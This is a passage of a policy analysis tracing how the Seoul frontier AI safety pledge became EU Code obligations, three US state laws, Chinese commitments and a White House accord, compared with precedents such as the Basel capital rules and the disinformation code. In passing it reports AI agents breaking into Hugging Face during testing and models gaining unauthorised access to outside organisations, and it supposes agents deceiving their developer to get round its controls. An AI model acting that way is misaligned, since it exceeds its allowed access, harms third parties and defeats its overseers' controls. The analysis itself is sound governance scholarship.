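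Even if OpenAI missed the deadline, the Commission would have trouble punishing it for that alone. The deadline fell eight days before the enforcement powers began, during the year in which the Commission had promised signatories leniency. Article 55 requires reporting only "without undue delay", so a report on the seventh day could comply with the law even if it breached the Code. If OpenAI never reported a reportable incident, the Commission could argue that the breach continued after 2 August.

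Without waiting for an incident report, the AI Office can use Article 91 to request OpenAI's records of the attack and the updated Model Report that the Code requires after a serious incident. This power makes a missing report less damaging when the press has already covered the event, but it helps much less when only the company knows about the incident.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. The tests went back to April, but the Code's five-day reporting deadline starts only when a company learns of its model's involvement. Borak also mentions hacking incidents involving Meta's models. Meta has not signed the Code, so it only has to report to the AI Office without undue delay.

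The Commission's public response sharpened over the autumn. In September a spokesman said it was high time for providers to put their affairs in order and get their most advanced models under control. Virkkunen told interviewers in October that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, but added that such warnings might be marketing.

Her statement resembles the Code's stop clause but covers only release. At Hugging Face, the models did harm while OpenAI was still testing them, and a recall or a sales ban would not have prevented that. The more relevant parts of the Code are the duty to keep risks acceptable during development and the rules on isolated environments. To enforce these, the AI Office needs to know what happens inside a company before it releases a model.

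### Complaints and whistleblowers

Employees are one source of that knowledge. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three channels that the AI Office has opened:

| Channel | Who can use it | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Tool | People who work with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models | Possible violations of the Act |
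| Channel for downstream providers | Businesses that build AI systems on someone else's model | Alleged infringements by the model's provider |
| Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | Alleged infringements by providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises |

The Whistleblower Tool largely meets the request that the Code's chairs made in July 2025, although the announcement doesn't mention rules on response times. The Commission promises that the tool is secure and that reports will remain confidential.

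Article 89(2) gives downstream providers the right to complain. If a bank built a customer assistant on Heron and found that users could easily turn it into a hacking tool, the bank could send its evidence to the AI Office. According to Mondaq, the complaint could lead to a formal request for information. It would not determine whether the developer was liable. If the Commission opened proceedings because of the complaint and then wanted to close them, it would first have to let the bank comment.

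Anyone can use the Complaint Tool, but it is for complaints about AI systems. A watchdog group that thinks a company has set its cyber tier too high has a less obvious route, because tiers fall under the rules for models. It could publish its analysis and hope that the scientific panel takes it up. The panel has 60 members and can issue alerts and ask the Commission to request information.

### The July 2026 amendment and the AI Office's capacity

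The Digital Omnibus, the regulation that amended the AI Act in July, left the powers over models essentially unchanged, as Lawfare had expected from the proposal, but gave the AI Office new responsibilities for AI systems. With some exceptions, the office now has sole charge of systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the office's powers over these systems are in several respects stronger than its powers over the underlying models.

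| | AI systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | Voluntary, or binding by decision | Binding |
| Inspections of company premises | Yes | No express power in Articles 91 to 93 |
| Daily penalties for continued refusal | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | Article 101 mentions such payments but sets no rate |
| Publicity | The AI Office must publish decisions on breaches and binding commitments | The Commission must tell the AI Board about fines |

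An inspector could therefore visit a company's offices to check a chatbot, but evaluating the model behind it depends on access that the company provides. A suspected breach of Article 55 does not justify such a visit, because the inspection power is for enforcing the rules on AI systems.

The additional work falls on a small staff. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety before the enforcement powers began. The Code's chairs had asked for 100 in the safety unit alone. Lawfare cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Forty people can read the replies from 30 companies, but repeating a frontier developer's tests would take much more time, specialist skill and computing power.

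The Commission has begun to build that capacity. According to etailment, it is setting up its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, as the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. His work includes model testing and evaluation. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also provides support.

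### The study on Commitment 8

The AI Office also has to decide what the Code's looser terms mean before it can tell whether a signatory has followed them. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published a study on one part of this problem, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. It deals with Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk.

The study concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. This measure covers how work is divided among the people who oversee, own, monitor and check risk. The study interprets the measure as if it were a statute, from its wording, context and purpose. It also applies the EU law principles of proportionality, under which a duty should not demand more than its aim requires, and *effet utile*, under which an interpretation should give a rule practical effect.

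These methods could settle a dispute over Heron. Suppose its developer made the head of research responsible both for the risks of training the model and for assuring the board that the company controls them well. The head of research would be checking their own work, which defeats the purpose of assurance, even though the company could say it had assigned every responsibility. Proportionality might still allow a very small developer to combine some of the other roles.

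The study draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. It doesn't bind companies, but it addresses a known weakness of their frameworks, the lack of an internal auditor who checks the whole risk management system. The AI Office can now require each signatory, under Article 91, to say who does that job.

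## Other successors to the pledge

California, New York and Illinois have also made the voluntary safety framework a legal duty. Their laws require the largest developers to publish and follow their frameworks, and each state's attorney general can seek a penalty from a company that breaks its own framework. Under the EU's Code, companies publish only summaries, and only where necessary, and breaking a framework is not in itself illegal. But the Code forbids companies to proceed with a model unless they have found its risks acceptable, and the state laws have no equivalent rule.

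### California's SB 53

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk and required every developer it covered to hire an outside auditor. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and commissioned an expert report, which became the basis for SB 53, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

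*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. A frontier developer with less revenue needs no framework, but it must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses. The Seoul pledge made no exception for small companies.

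SB 53 builds openly on what companies were already doing. Its findings call published frameworks "an industry best practice" but describe some developers' reporting as inconsistent and insufficient. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, claims that the law "codifies these voluntary commitments" and names Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that made them. Neither text mentions Seoul, so the commitments could also include those made at the White House in 2023.

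Under California's SB 53, a company's framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the dangers of internal use. Most of these also appear in the pledge. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each one, and the law sets no minimum standard. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a company could lawfully announce that it does essentially nothing about these risks. A company that found a catastrophic risk in a model already on sale would have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it.

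The law is stronger where a company has made a specific promise. If Heron were large enough to be covered, and its developer had published a promise to give every model a hundred attempts on the simulated network, running only twenty would break the law. The Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million per violation. In the EU, the AI Office would have to show that twenty attempts did not satisfy Article 55, but the fine could reach €60 million.

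The developer could also change its promise, but it must publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. If it raised its cyber threshold on 1 March and released Heron the next day, the public might not learn of the change until the end of the month. The Seoul preamble also let companies change their approach publicly, though it set no deadline for giving reasons.

California keeps the pledge's central promise that companies will publish their frameworks. Wiener's office contrasts this with the EU, where companies disclose their frameworks privately to a government agency, and concedes that the Californian documents are "more high level". Companies may remove trade secrets without weighing the harm publication would do them against its benefit to society, which the pledge required them to do. But they must describe what kind of material they removed and why,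 as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

**Models kept inside a company.** Kestrel, the hypothetical model that engineers in California use but never sell, might escape the EU's rules. It was trained with ten times the EU's compute threshold, which is exactly California's threshold. Because California counts fine-tuning, any further training would put it over. If its developer had enough revenue, it would have to explain in its framework how it manages the risks of internal use. It would also have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. The office could not order the company to stop using the model, and the summaries are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public.

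California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer could therefore cite a textbook to claim this exclusion, but not a rival's chatbot that gives out the same weapon recipe. This is stricter than the frameworks of Meta and others, which make allowances for what competitors have released.

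In other concessions before the final vote, the legislature dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It also limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The attack on Hugging Face caused no reported deaths or injuries, so OpenAI would probably have to report a similar attack only if its agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls and the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk.

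### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature also began with a stricter bill. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed, required companies to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

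The March 2026 amendment aligned the Act with California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows that the amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with one whose section headings cover transparency and reporting but no ban on release. According to Davis Polk, large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

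In both states, legislators voted for a legal limit on releasing dangerous models, and the governor's objections led to a transparency law instead. But New York gave its Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules, which it might use to specify what a framework must contain. In California, a state department only recommends updates to the law's definitions, which take effect only if the legislature acts.

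Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The Act uses California's compute and revenue thresholds and requires large developers to "establish, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same 30-day rule for publishing changes.

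| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Same as California |
| Publication | Required | Required | Required |
| Departing from the framework | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
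| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

Law firms give different starting dates for the Illinois law. Latham & Watkins gives 1 January 2027, with some duties starting a year later, while Cooley gives 1 January 2028. Both say audits start in 2028.

The main addition is an annual audit, for which a large developer must hire an independent expert with no financial conflict of interest. Wilson Sonsini explains that the auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The auditor assesses whether the company has substantially complied and whether its internal controls work. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted report, and sends both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Greenberg Traurig.

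Americans for Responsible Innovation had criticised SB 53 for having no systematic way to verify compliance, which left enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Illinois addresses that criticism, but not the one that a company can set itself low standards. An auditor could confirm that Heron's developer ran all hundred attempts and applied the promised safeguards, and could report full compliance even if the developer had set its threshold at ninety successes.

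Outside evaluators under the EU's Code instead test the model itself. Whether a developer has kept its promises doesn't determine whether its model is dangerous, so neither check replaces the other.

Illinois requires an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors. California already requires all of this, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes these requirements as going beyond California's law. New York has no whistleblower provisions.

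### The India summit

The international summits moved on to other subjects. In the introduction to *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays on the India summit, Singh describes a shift from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley to AI's real-world effects in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the closing declaration in New Delhi, which sets out voluntary principles on subjects such as access, trust and cooperation (CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*).

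Companies also made new promises there, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. In the first, they agreed to support government policy by helping to produce evidence on how people use AI (Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*). The second is about testing models in more languages and cultural settings. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* reports that Indian developers such as Sarvam and Soket joined the leading frontier companies, and lists jobs among the policy areas the usage data should inform.

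Neither commitment asks a company to set a threshold, publish a safety framework or hold back a model. Testing in more languages could still reduce severe risks, for instance if it showed that Heron refused to write attack tools in English but agreed in Tamil. The New Delhi commitments leave the Seoul pledge, which has no end date, in place but don't follow it up. A summit was the natural occasion to ask the eight companies whose frameworks were missing to provide them.

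No government is known to be tracking the pledge now, and the public counts of which signatories kept it have come from non-profits and academic researchers.

### The Chinese commitments

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments under the country's AI Industry Alliance. They include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, none of which had joined the Seoul pledge. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* finds that the text closely mirrors the Seoul commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) identifies three promises worded similarly in both texts: to attack their own models to find severe threats, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up an internal safety organisation.

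The nearest equivalent to a Seoul threshold in the Chinese commitments is the promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines". Under both, the company itself decides in advance how much risk is too much, but the Seoul text also backs its threshold with the stop clause. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) summarises the Chinese text as covering safety teams, testing, data protection, infrastructure security, transparency and research, and mentions no promise to halt.

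The summary also does not mention a duty to publish a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba still had no public framework when the Future of Life Institute looked for one in 2025, so outsiders cannot tell whether or where these companies have set baselines. Still, the commitments show that the idea of setting limits in advance had spread beyond the companies that signed in Seoul.

### The White House accord

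On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All six companies had made the Seoul pledge, but Meta and Nvidia had not signed the EU's Code. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes promises of internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The internal controls largely repeat paragraph VI of the Seoul pledge, in which companies agreed to assign responsibilities and keep their governance under review. The auditor and the board committee are new, since companies in Seoul promised only to explain what part, if any, outsiders played.

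Trump also said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, whereas the Seoul pledge had no monitor. An overseer could embarrass a company that ignored its auditor, but the company would not have broken any law. Illinois law will require yearly audits from 2028, so for the companies it covers, the accord may be useful mainly because it starts earlier.

In June, OpenAI's Chris Lehane had welcomed an executive order on AI and said safety frameworks should "continue to be developed through democratic institutions" (Fortune (2026)). The accord is between executives and a president. No legislature debated it, and a later president could drop it without a vote.

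### Where each part of the pledge went

| Part of the Seoul pledge | Strongest successor | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | The three state laws | Covers only developers with high revenue |
| Follow the framework | Illinois SB 315 | The auditor need not judge whether the framework is good enough |
| Set thresholds | The EU's Code | Each company chooses its own level |
| Stop if safeguards fail | The EU's Code | May not reach a model used only inside a company outside the EU |
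| Consult home governments on thresholds | None of the laws, nor the Code | |
| Include Chinese developers | China's own commitments | Voluntary, with few public details |

The American laws follow the pledge more directly than the Code does, because they make a company's own published commitments enforceable. But the Code keeps more of the pledge's restrictions on what a company may do with a dangerous model. California and New York both considered a legal limit on release and dropped it.

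A large developer that sells in Europe and America and has signed the Code is subject to both systems, which partly fill each other's gaps. But the public framework, which a state attorney general can enforce, does not have to include a promise to stop.

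## How voluntary rules became binding in other technologies

Biologists, bank supervisors and internet platforms have all written voluntary rules that later gained legal weight. American biologists could lose their grants for breaking the rules on recombinant DNA, and European banks had to follow an international accord on capital once a directive enacted it. Internet platforms cut nearly a third of their disinformation commitments a few months before auditors began to check them, which is the closest precedent for what AI companies might do with the EU's Code. A fourth set of voluntary rules, on tracking people across websites, never became binding.

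### How soft law hardens, and how it can hold law back

Legislators often copy a practice that companies have already tried. This is less risky for legislators, because opponents can hardly call the practice unworkable and officials know where it has failed. Abbott and Snidal, quoted in Shaffer and Pollack's *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010), call soft law "a way station to harder legalization" in some cases.

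A court or regulator can also give a voluntary standard force without any new law, by using it to interpret a vague legal term. Shaffer and Pollack note that a non-binding text can influence how a judge reads a binding one. Judges can even require more than an industry's usual practice, as in the 1932 American case of the *T.J. Hooper*. Two tugboats without working radio receivers missed the forecast of a storm and lost their barges in it. No law required receivers, and the court knew of only one company that supplied them to its tugs. Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

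Companies that already pay to follow a rule may want the law to impose that rule on their competitors. The economists Salop and Scheffman argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can gain from a measure that raises its own costs if it raises its rivals' costs more.

A scandal can win the votes needed to make a voluntary code binding. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a proposal may wait for years until a crisis or a change of government makes it possible. Anyone with a draft ready at that moment has an advantage, and a voluntary code is convenient to use as that draft.

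Voluntary rules can also delay binding ones. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains how companies can prevent legislation by improving just enough that campaigning for a strict law is no longer worth the effort. European carmakers promised in 1998 to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. They missed the target, and the EU adopted a binding limit only in 2009.

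Shaffer and Pollack argue that governments and companies sometimes promote soft law to undermine existing hard law. They expect this mainly where powerful states disagree about who should bear the burden. Linking soft and hard rules in such a dispute can make the soft rules less flexible, because people start to bargain over them as if they were law, and can make the hard rules less predictable.

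### Recombinant DNA: rules attached to grants

Recombinant DNA is genetic material joined together from different sources. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to pause some experiments with it, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the pause with precautions that depended on the risk. Riskier experiments required a more secure laboratory and bacteria too weak to survive outside it.

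The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976, sixteen months after Asilomar. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment and banned some work outright, including the deliberate release of altered organisms. NIH could enforce them without a new statute by withholding funding. Under the December 1978 revision, a university that took NIH grants for this research had to apply the guidelines to all its recombinant DNA work, whoever paid for it. NIH used this power against Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who lost grants after he used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval.

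NIH made the Asilomar rules stricter, and scientists who depended on its grants had no practical way to opt out. The feared outbreaks did not happen, and by the early 1980s NIH had greatly loosened the rules, exempting most experiments.

NIH could only invite private companies to follow its guidelines. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, made them compulsory within the city in 1977. Several bills in Congress would have extended controls to companies nationwide, but scientists lobbied against them and none passed. The guidelines therefore became binding on universities but gave Congress a reason not to regulate companies. The historian Susan Wright criticizes this outcome in *Molecular Politics* (1994), arguing that scientists and the new biotechnology industry shaped policy to minimize outside control. Defenders of the outcome can reply that the early fears had proved exaggerated,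 so a law written in 1977 would soon have been too strict.

### Bank capital: an accord and then a directive

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central bankers and supervisors whose decisions have no legal force. In July 1988 it agreed that internationally active banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. A loan of €100 million to a company counted in full, so the bank needed €8 million of capital. Home mortgages counted at half their value, and loans to the governments of rich countries did not count.

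The European Community put the 8% ratio into a directive in December 1989. It applied from January 1993, four and a half years after the accord, and covered banks whether or not they did international business.

The Basel Accord came about largely because the United States wanted to bind its banks' foreign competitors. After Latin American governments stopped paying their debts in 1982, the US Congress told regulators to make banks hold more capital, and American banks complained that their Japanese competitors held far less. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, conclude that American policymakers used the accord to shift some of the cost onto foreign banks.

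In response to the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee wrote stricter standards, known as Basel III. The EU enacted most of them in 2013 but weakened some. In December 2014 the Committee graded the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", partly because they exempted banks from a capital charge on derivatives contracts with many companies, pension funds and governments. National supervisors, and the European Central Bank for the largest banks, enforce the EU's text, so banks could legally use the exemption even though it departed from the accord.

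Banks could not withdraw from a directive, but they could rearrange their business to avoid its requirements. The 1988 accord required no capital for lending commitments of up to a year, so banks sold 364-day credit lines. Governments also watched what competing countries did. The EU has twice postponed newer rules on trading risk, first to 2026 and then to 2027, largely because the United States had not applied its own version. AI companies make the same argument in their competitor clauses, and governments continued to make it about banking after the rules became binding.

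### Do Not Track: a promise that lapsed

Do Not Track was a web browser setting that users could switch on to send every website a request not to track them across the internet. Websites could ignore the request. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, backed the idea in December 2010. In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, promised at a White House event that its members would honour the setting.

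Nobody had settled what the promise meant. Advertisers thought it should stop targeted adverts, while privacy groups thought it should stop companies from collecting the data. Then Microsoft announced that its next browser would have the setting on by default. The advertisers refused to honour a choice that users had not made themselves, and in September 2013 the Alliance left the group writing the standard. The group closed in January 2019 because too few websites had adopted its work.

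Congress passed no law on the Do Not Track browser setting. California passed one in 2013, but it only required websites to disclose how they responded to the setting, so a website could comply by saying that it ignored it. Under California's newer privacy law, a business must treat a different browser signal, the Global Privacy Control, as a refusal to let it sell personal data. The cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 to settle a case in which the state accused it of ignoring that signal, among other things.

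### The disinformation code, 2018 to 2026

Platforms and advertisers agreed on the first EU Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. The Commission found shortcomings and published guidance on them in May 2021, and 34 signatories presented a stronger version in June 2022. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Disinformation*, that version has 44 commitments and 128 measures, including labelling political adverts, giving researchers access to data and working with fact-checkers. Each company chooses which commitments to accept.

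From the start, the signatories meant the 2022 code to become part of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms. Article 35 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to reduce the systemic risks they create, and the code was supposed to supply the detail. This duty is about as broad as the duty to "assess and mitigate" in Article 55 of the AI Act.

Compliance with the EU's disinformation code was patchy while the code was purely voluntary. *But did they really?*, a study of the reports that platforms filed in early 2023, found only partial compliance, with some figures missing or incomplete. EDMO's *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) evaluated Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok for the first half of 2024. It concluded that none of the four was doing enough, according to Desmarais (2025) in *Big Tech isn't doing enough to fight disinformation,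 EU body says*.

Twitter signed the EU's disinformation code before Elon Musk bought the company. In early 2023 it was the only major platform not to file a complete report, according to The Irish Times' *Twitter withdraws from EU disinformation code, commissioner says* (2023). It left the code that May, three months before the Digital Services Act's (DSA) rules for large platforms took effect. Commissioner Thierry Breton responded that its obligations remained: "You can run but you can't hide." In December 2025 the Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million under the DSA, partly for its poor archive of adverts and its failure to give researchers access to public data. The code covers both subjects.

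The other large platforms stayed in the code but accepted fewer measures. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compares the lists of measures they filed in 2022 and in January 2025, when the code was about to become part of the DSA framework. The table adds up the paper's counts for each company's services, so a measure that Google accepted for both Search and YouTube counts twice.

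| Company | Services | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Bing, LinkedIn, Microsoft Advertising | 223 | 101 | −55% |
| TikTok | TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Google | Search, YouTube, Google Advertising | 216 | 155 | −28% |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp | 292 | 253 | −13% |
| All four | Eleven services | 845 | 581 | −31% |

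The companies made their deepest cuts where the work was expensive or contentious. They cut measures on fact-checking by 64%, on political adverts by 55% and on support for researchers by 52%. They cut measures on monitoring the code by only 19% and on its permanent task force by 5%, so a larger share of the remaining measures was about running the code.

Legal force was probably one cause. Once the code came under the DSA, independent auditors would check the commitments every year, and vague promises are easier to make when no auditor has to decide whether they were kept. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" when it dropped its promises on media literacy and safe design, arguing that such terms were too vague.

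Politics was another possible reason for the cuts. Mark Zuckerberg had announced on 7 January that Meta would end its US fact-checking programme, and Democracy Reporting International expected the new American administration to push for weaker digital rules. The Star's *Facebook, TikTok harden EU commitment to tackle disinformation* (2025) notes that the administration condemned the EU's rules on online content in February, a few weeks after the cuts. The companies might have cut some commitments that winter even if the code had stayed outside the law.

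The 31% also overstates the practical loss. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network says in *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) that some platforms gave up commitments they had ignored for years. In those cases, the list of commitments became more accurate and users lost nothing in practice. The network objects that the same companies still present themselves as signatories.

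TikTok and Meta qualified the fact-checking commitments they kept. TikTok will honour its commitments only if signatories with similar services do the same, and Meta reserved the right to reconsider its own. If Meta replaced fact-checkers in Europe with Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections, TikTok could drop its commitments too. Meta had not introduced Community Notes in the European Economic Area by mid-2026, according to medienmanager's *Was Plattformen gegen Desinformation unternehmen* (2026). But it has begun testing the system in 16 Latin American countries, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026).

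The Code of Practice on Disinformation became part of the DSA framework on 1 July 2025, about seven years after its first version, at the signatories' request. Companies may still decline to take part, so Democracy Reporting International goes too far in calling the code legally binding. A platform that declines has to show that its own measures work at least as well, and refusing without a valid explanation can count against it. Full adherence "may be considered as an appropriate risk mitigation measure", according to the European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation*.

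If the yearly audit finds a problem, the platform has a month to act on the auditor's recommendations and report back. Other audits under the DSA suggest that this may not be enough when a company is determined not to comply. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how Pornhub's auditor rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub still refuses to verify ages across its site, and only the Commission can punish a very large platform for such a refusal.

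The platforms' reports do not show whether the code works either. Meta removed 5,455,002 adverts from Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2026, of which 67,225 broke its rules on misinformation or inauthentic behaviour. As medienmanager points out, these figures do not show how much Meta missed or how many people saw the adverts before they were removed. In September 2026 the Commission said it would discuss the commitments with the platforms, but set no date.

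### What fits Seoul and the Code

| Voluntary rules | Time until they gained legal weight | Who enforces | Who left or stayed outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 16 months from Asilomar to the NIH guidelines | NIH, through grants | Private companies stayed outside |
| Bank capital | Four and a half years | National supervisors and the European Central Bank | No bank could leave |
| Do Not Track | Never | Nobody | The advertising industry left |
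| Disinformation code | About seven years | The Commission, with yearly audits | Twitter left and the others cut commitments |
| Seoul pledge and the EU's Code | Two years and two months from the pledge to the AI Office's enforcement powers | The AI Office | Meta declined to sign |

Interpretation fits the AI case best. Article 55 already bound the companies, and the Code gives the AI Office a detailed account of what the article's broad terms could mean. The office can also ask companies that never signed why they do less than most signatories. Judge Hand's reasoning would let the office object even when the whole industry had neglected a precaution, although his ruling, in an American case about tugboats, does not bind the office.

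Imitation only partly explains how the Code was written. Its drafters borrowed from company frameworks, but few of these existed when drafting began, and hardly any had a record of working. NIH could relax its guidelines on recombinant DNA because years of experiments had made the danger clearer. The AI Office may get less clear guidance from experience when it reviews the Code, because the Code's most important tests remain in dispute.

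There is less evidence that companies wanted the EU to bind their rivals, as American banks had wanted in the 1980s. During the drafting, providers mostly asked for looser terms. Anthropic comes closest, since it promised in 2024 to press the US government for regulation if a careless competitor ever led it to lower its own safeguards. A scandal explains the move to binding rules even less, because negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, more than two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in may still influence how the AI Office enforces the law and what the next version of the Code contains.

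The Seoul pledge came too late to delay the AI Act's duties. Voluntary pledges are more likely to delay binding rules in the United States, where Congress has passed no equivalent of the Act. California's 2013 law on Do Not Track shows the risk of rules that only require disclosure. The newer state laws on AI go further and require companies to follow the frameworks they publish.

### What the disinformation code suggests about withdrawals

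The platforms cut their commitments when outsiders were about to start checking compliance. AI companies faced a similar moment in August 2026, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, yet every Seoul signatory that had signed the Code was still on the list in September. One likely reason is that the disinformation code gained its legal role after companies had signed it, so they reconsidered what they had accepted, while the AI Code had a legal role from the outset. AI companies therefore negotiated over the drafts, and Meta refused to sign in the first place.

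The two codes also differ in what a company can opt out of. Microsoft could drop individual measures and remain a signatory, whereas a signatory of the AI Code has to accept or reject each chapter as a whole. The EU's newer code on labelling AI-generated content similarly has separate sections for providers and deployers, which companies may sign separately (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*). A company that dislikes the AI Code's rules on outside evaluators therefore has to comply with them, break them, or publicly give up the whole safety chapter.

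This makes it more embarrassing for signatories to drop commitments openly and gives them more reason to weaken them quietly. A signatory can keep every measure but raise the threshold for its cyber risk tier, much as banks kept to the 8% capital ratio but sold 364-day credit lines, which required no capital. Democracy Reporting International could count the commitments that platforms dropped because the Commission published the lists. Only the AI Office sees the complete safety frameworks, so its own staff would have to do a similar count for AI.

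Open withdrawals are most likely when the Code changes and companies have to decide whether to sign the new text. The first review is due by the summer of 2027. If one large developer refused to sign, others might follow, since several have frameworks that already take competitors' actions into account, like TikTok's commitments on fact-checking. X's fine shows that leaving a code does not remove the duties behind it. But the fine came two and a half years after Twitter left, and AI developers release several generations of models in that time.
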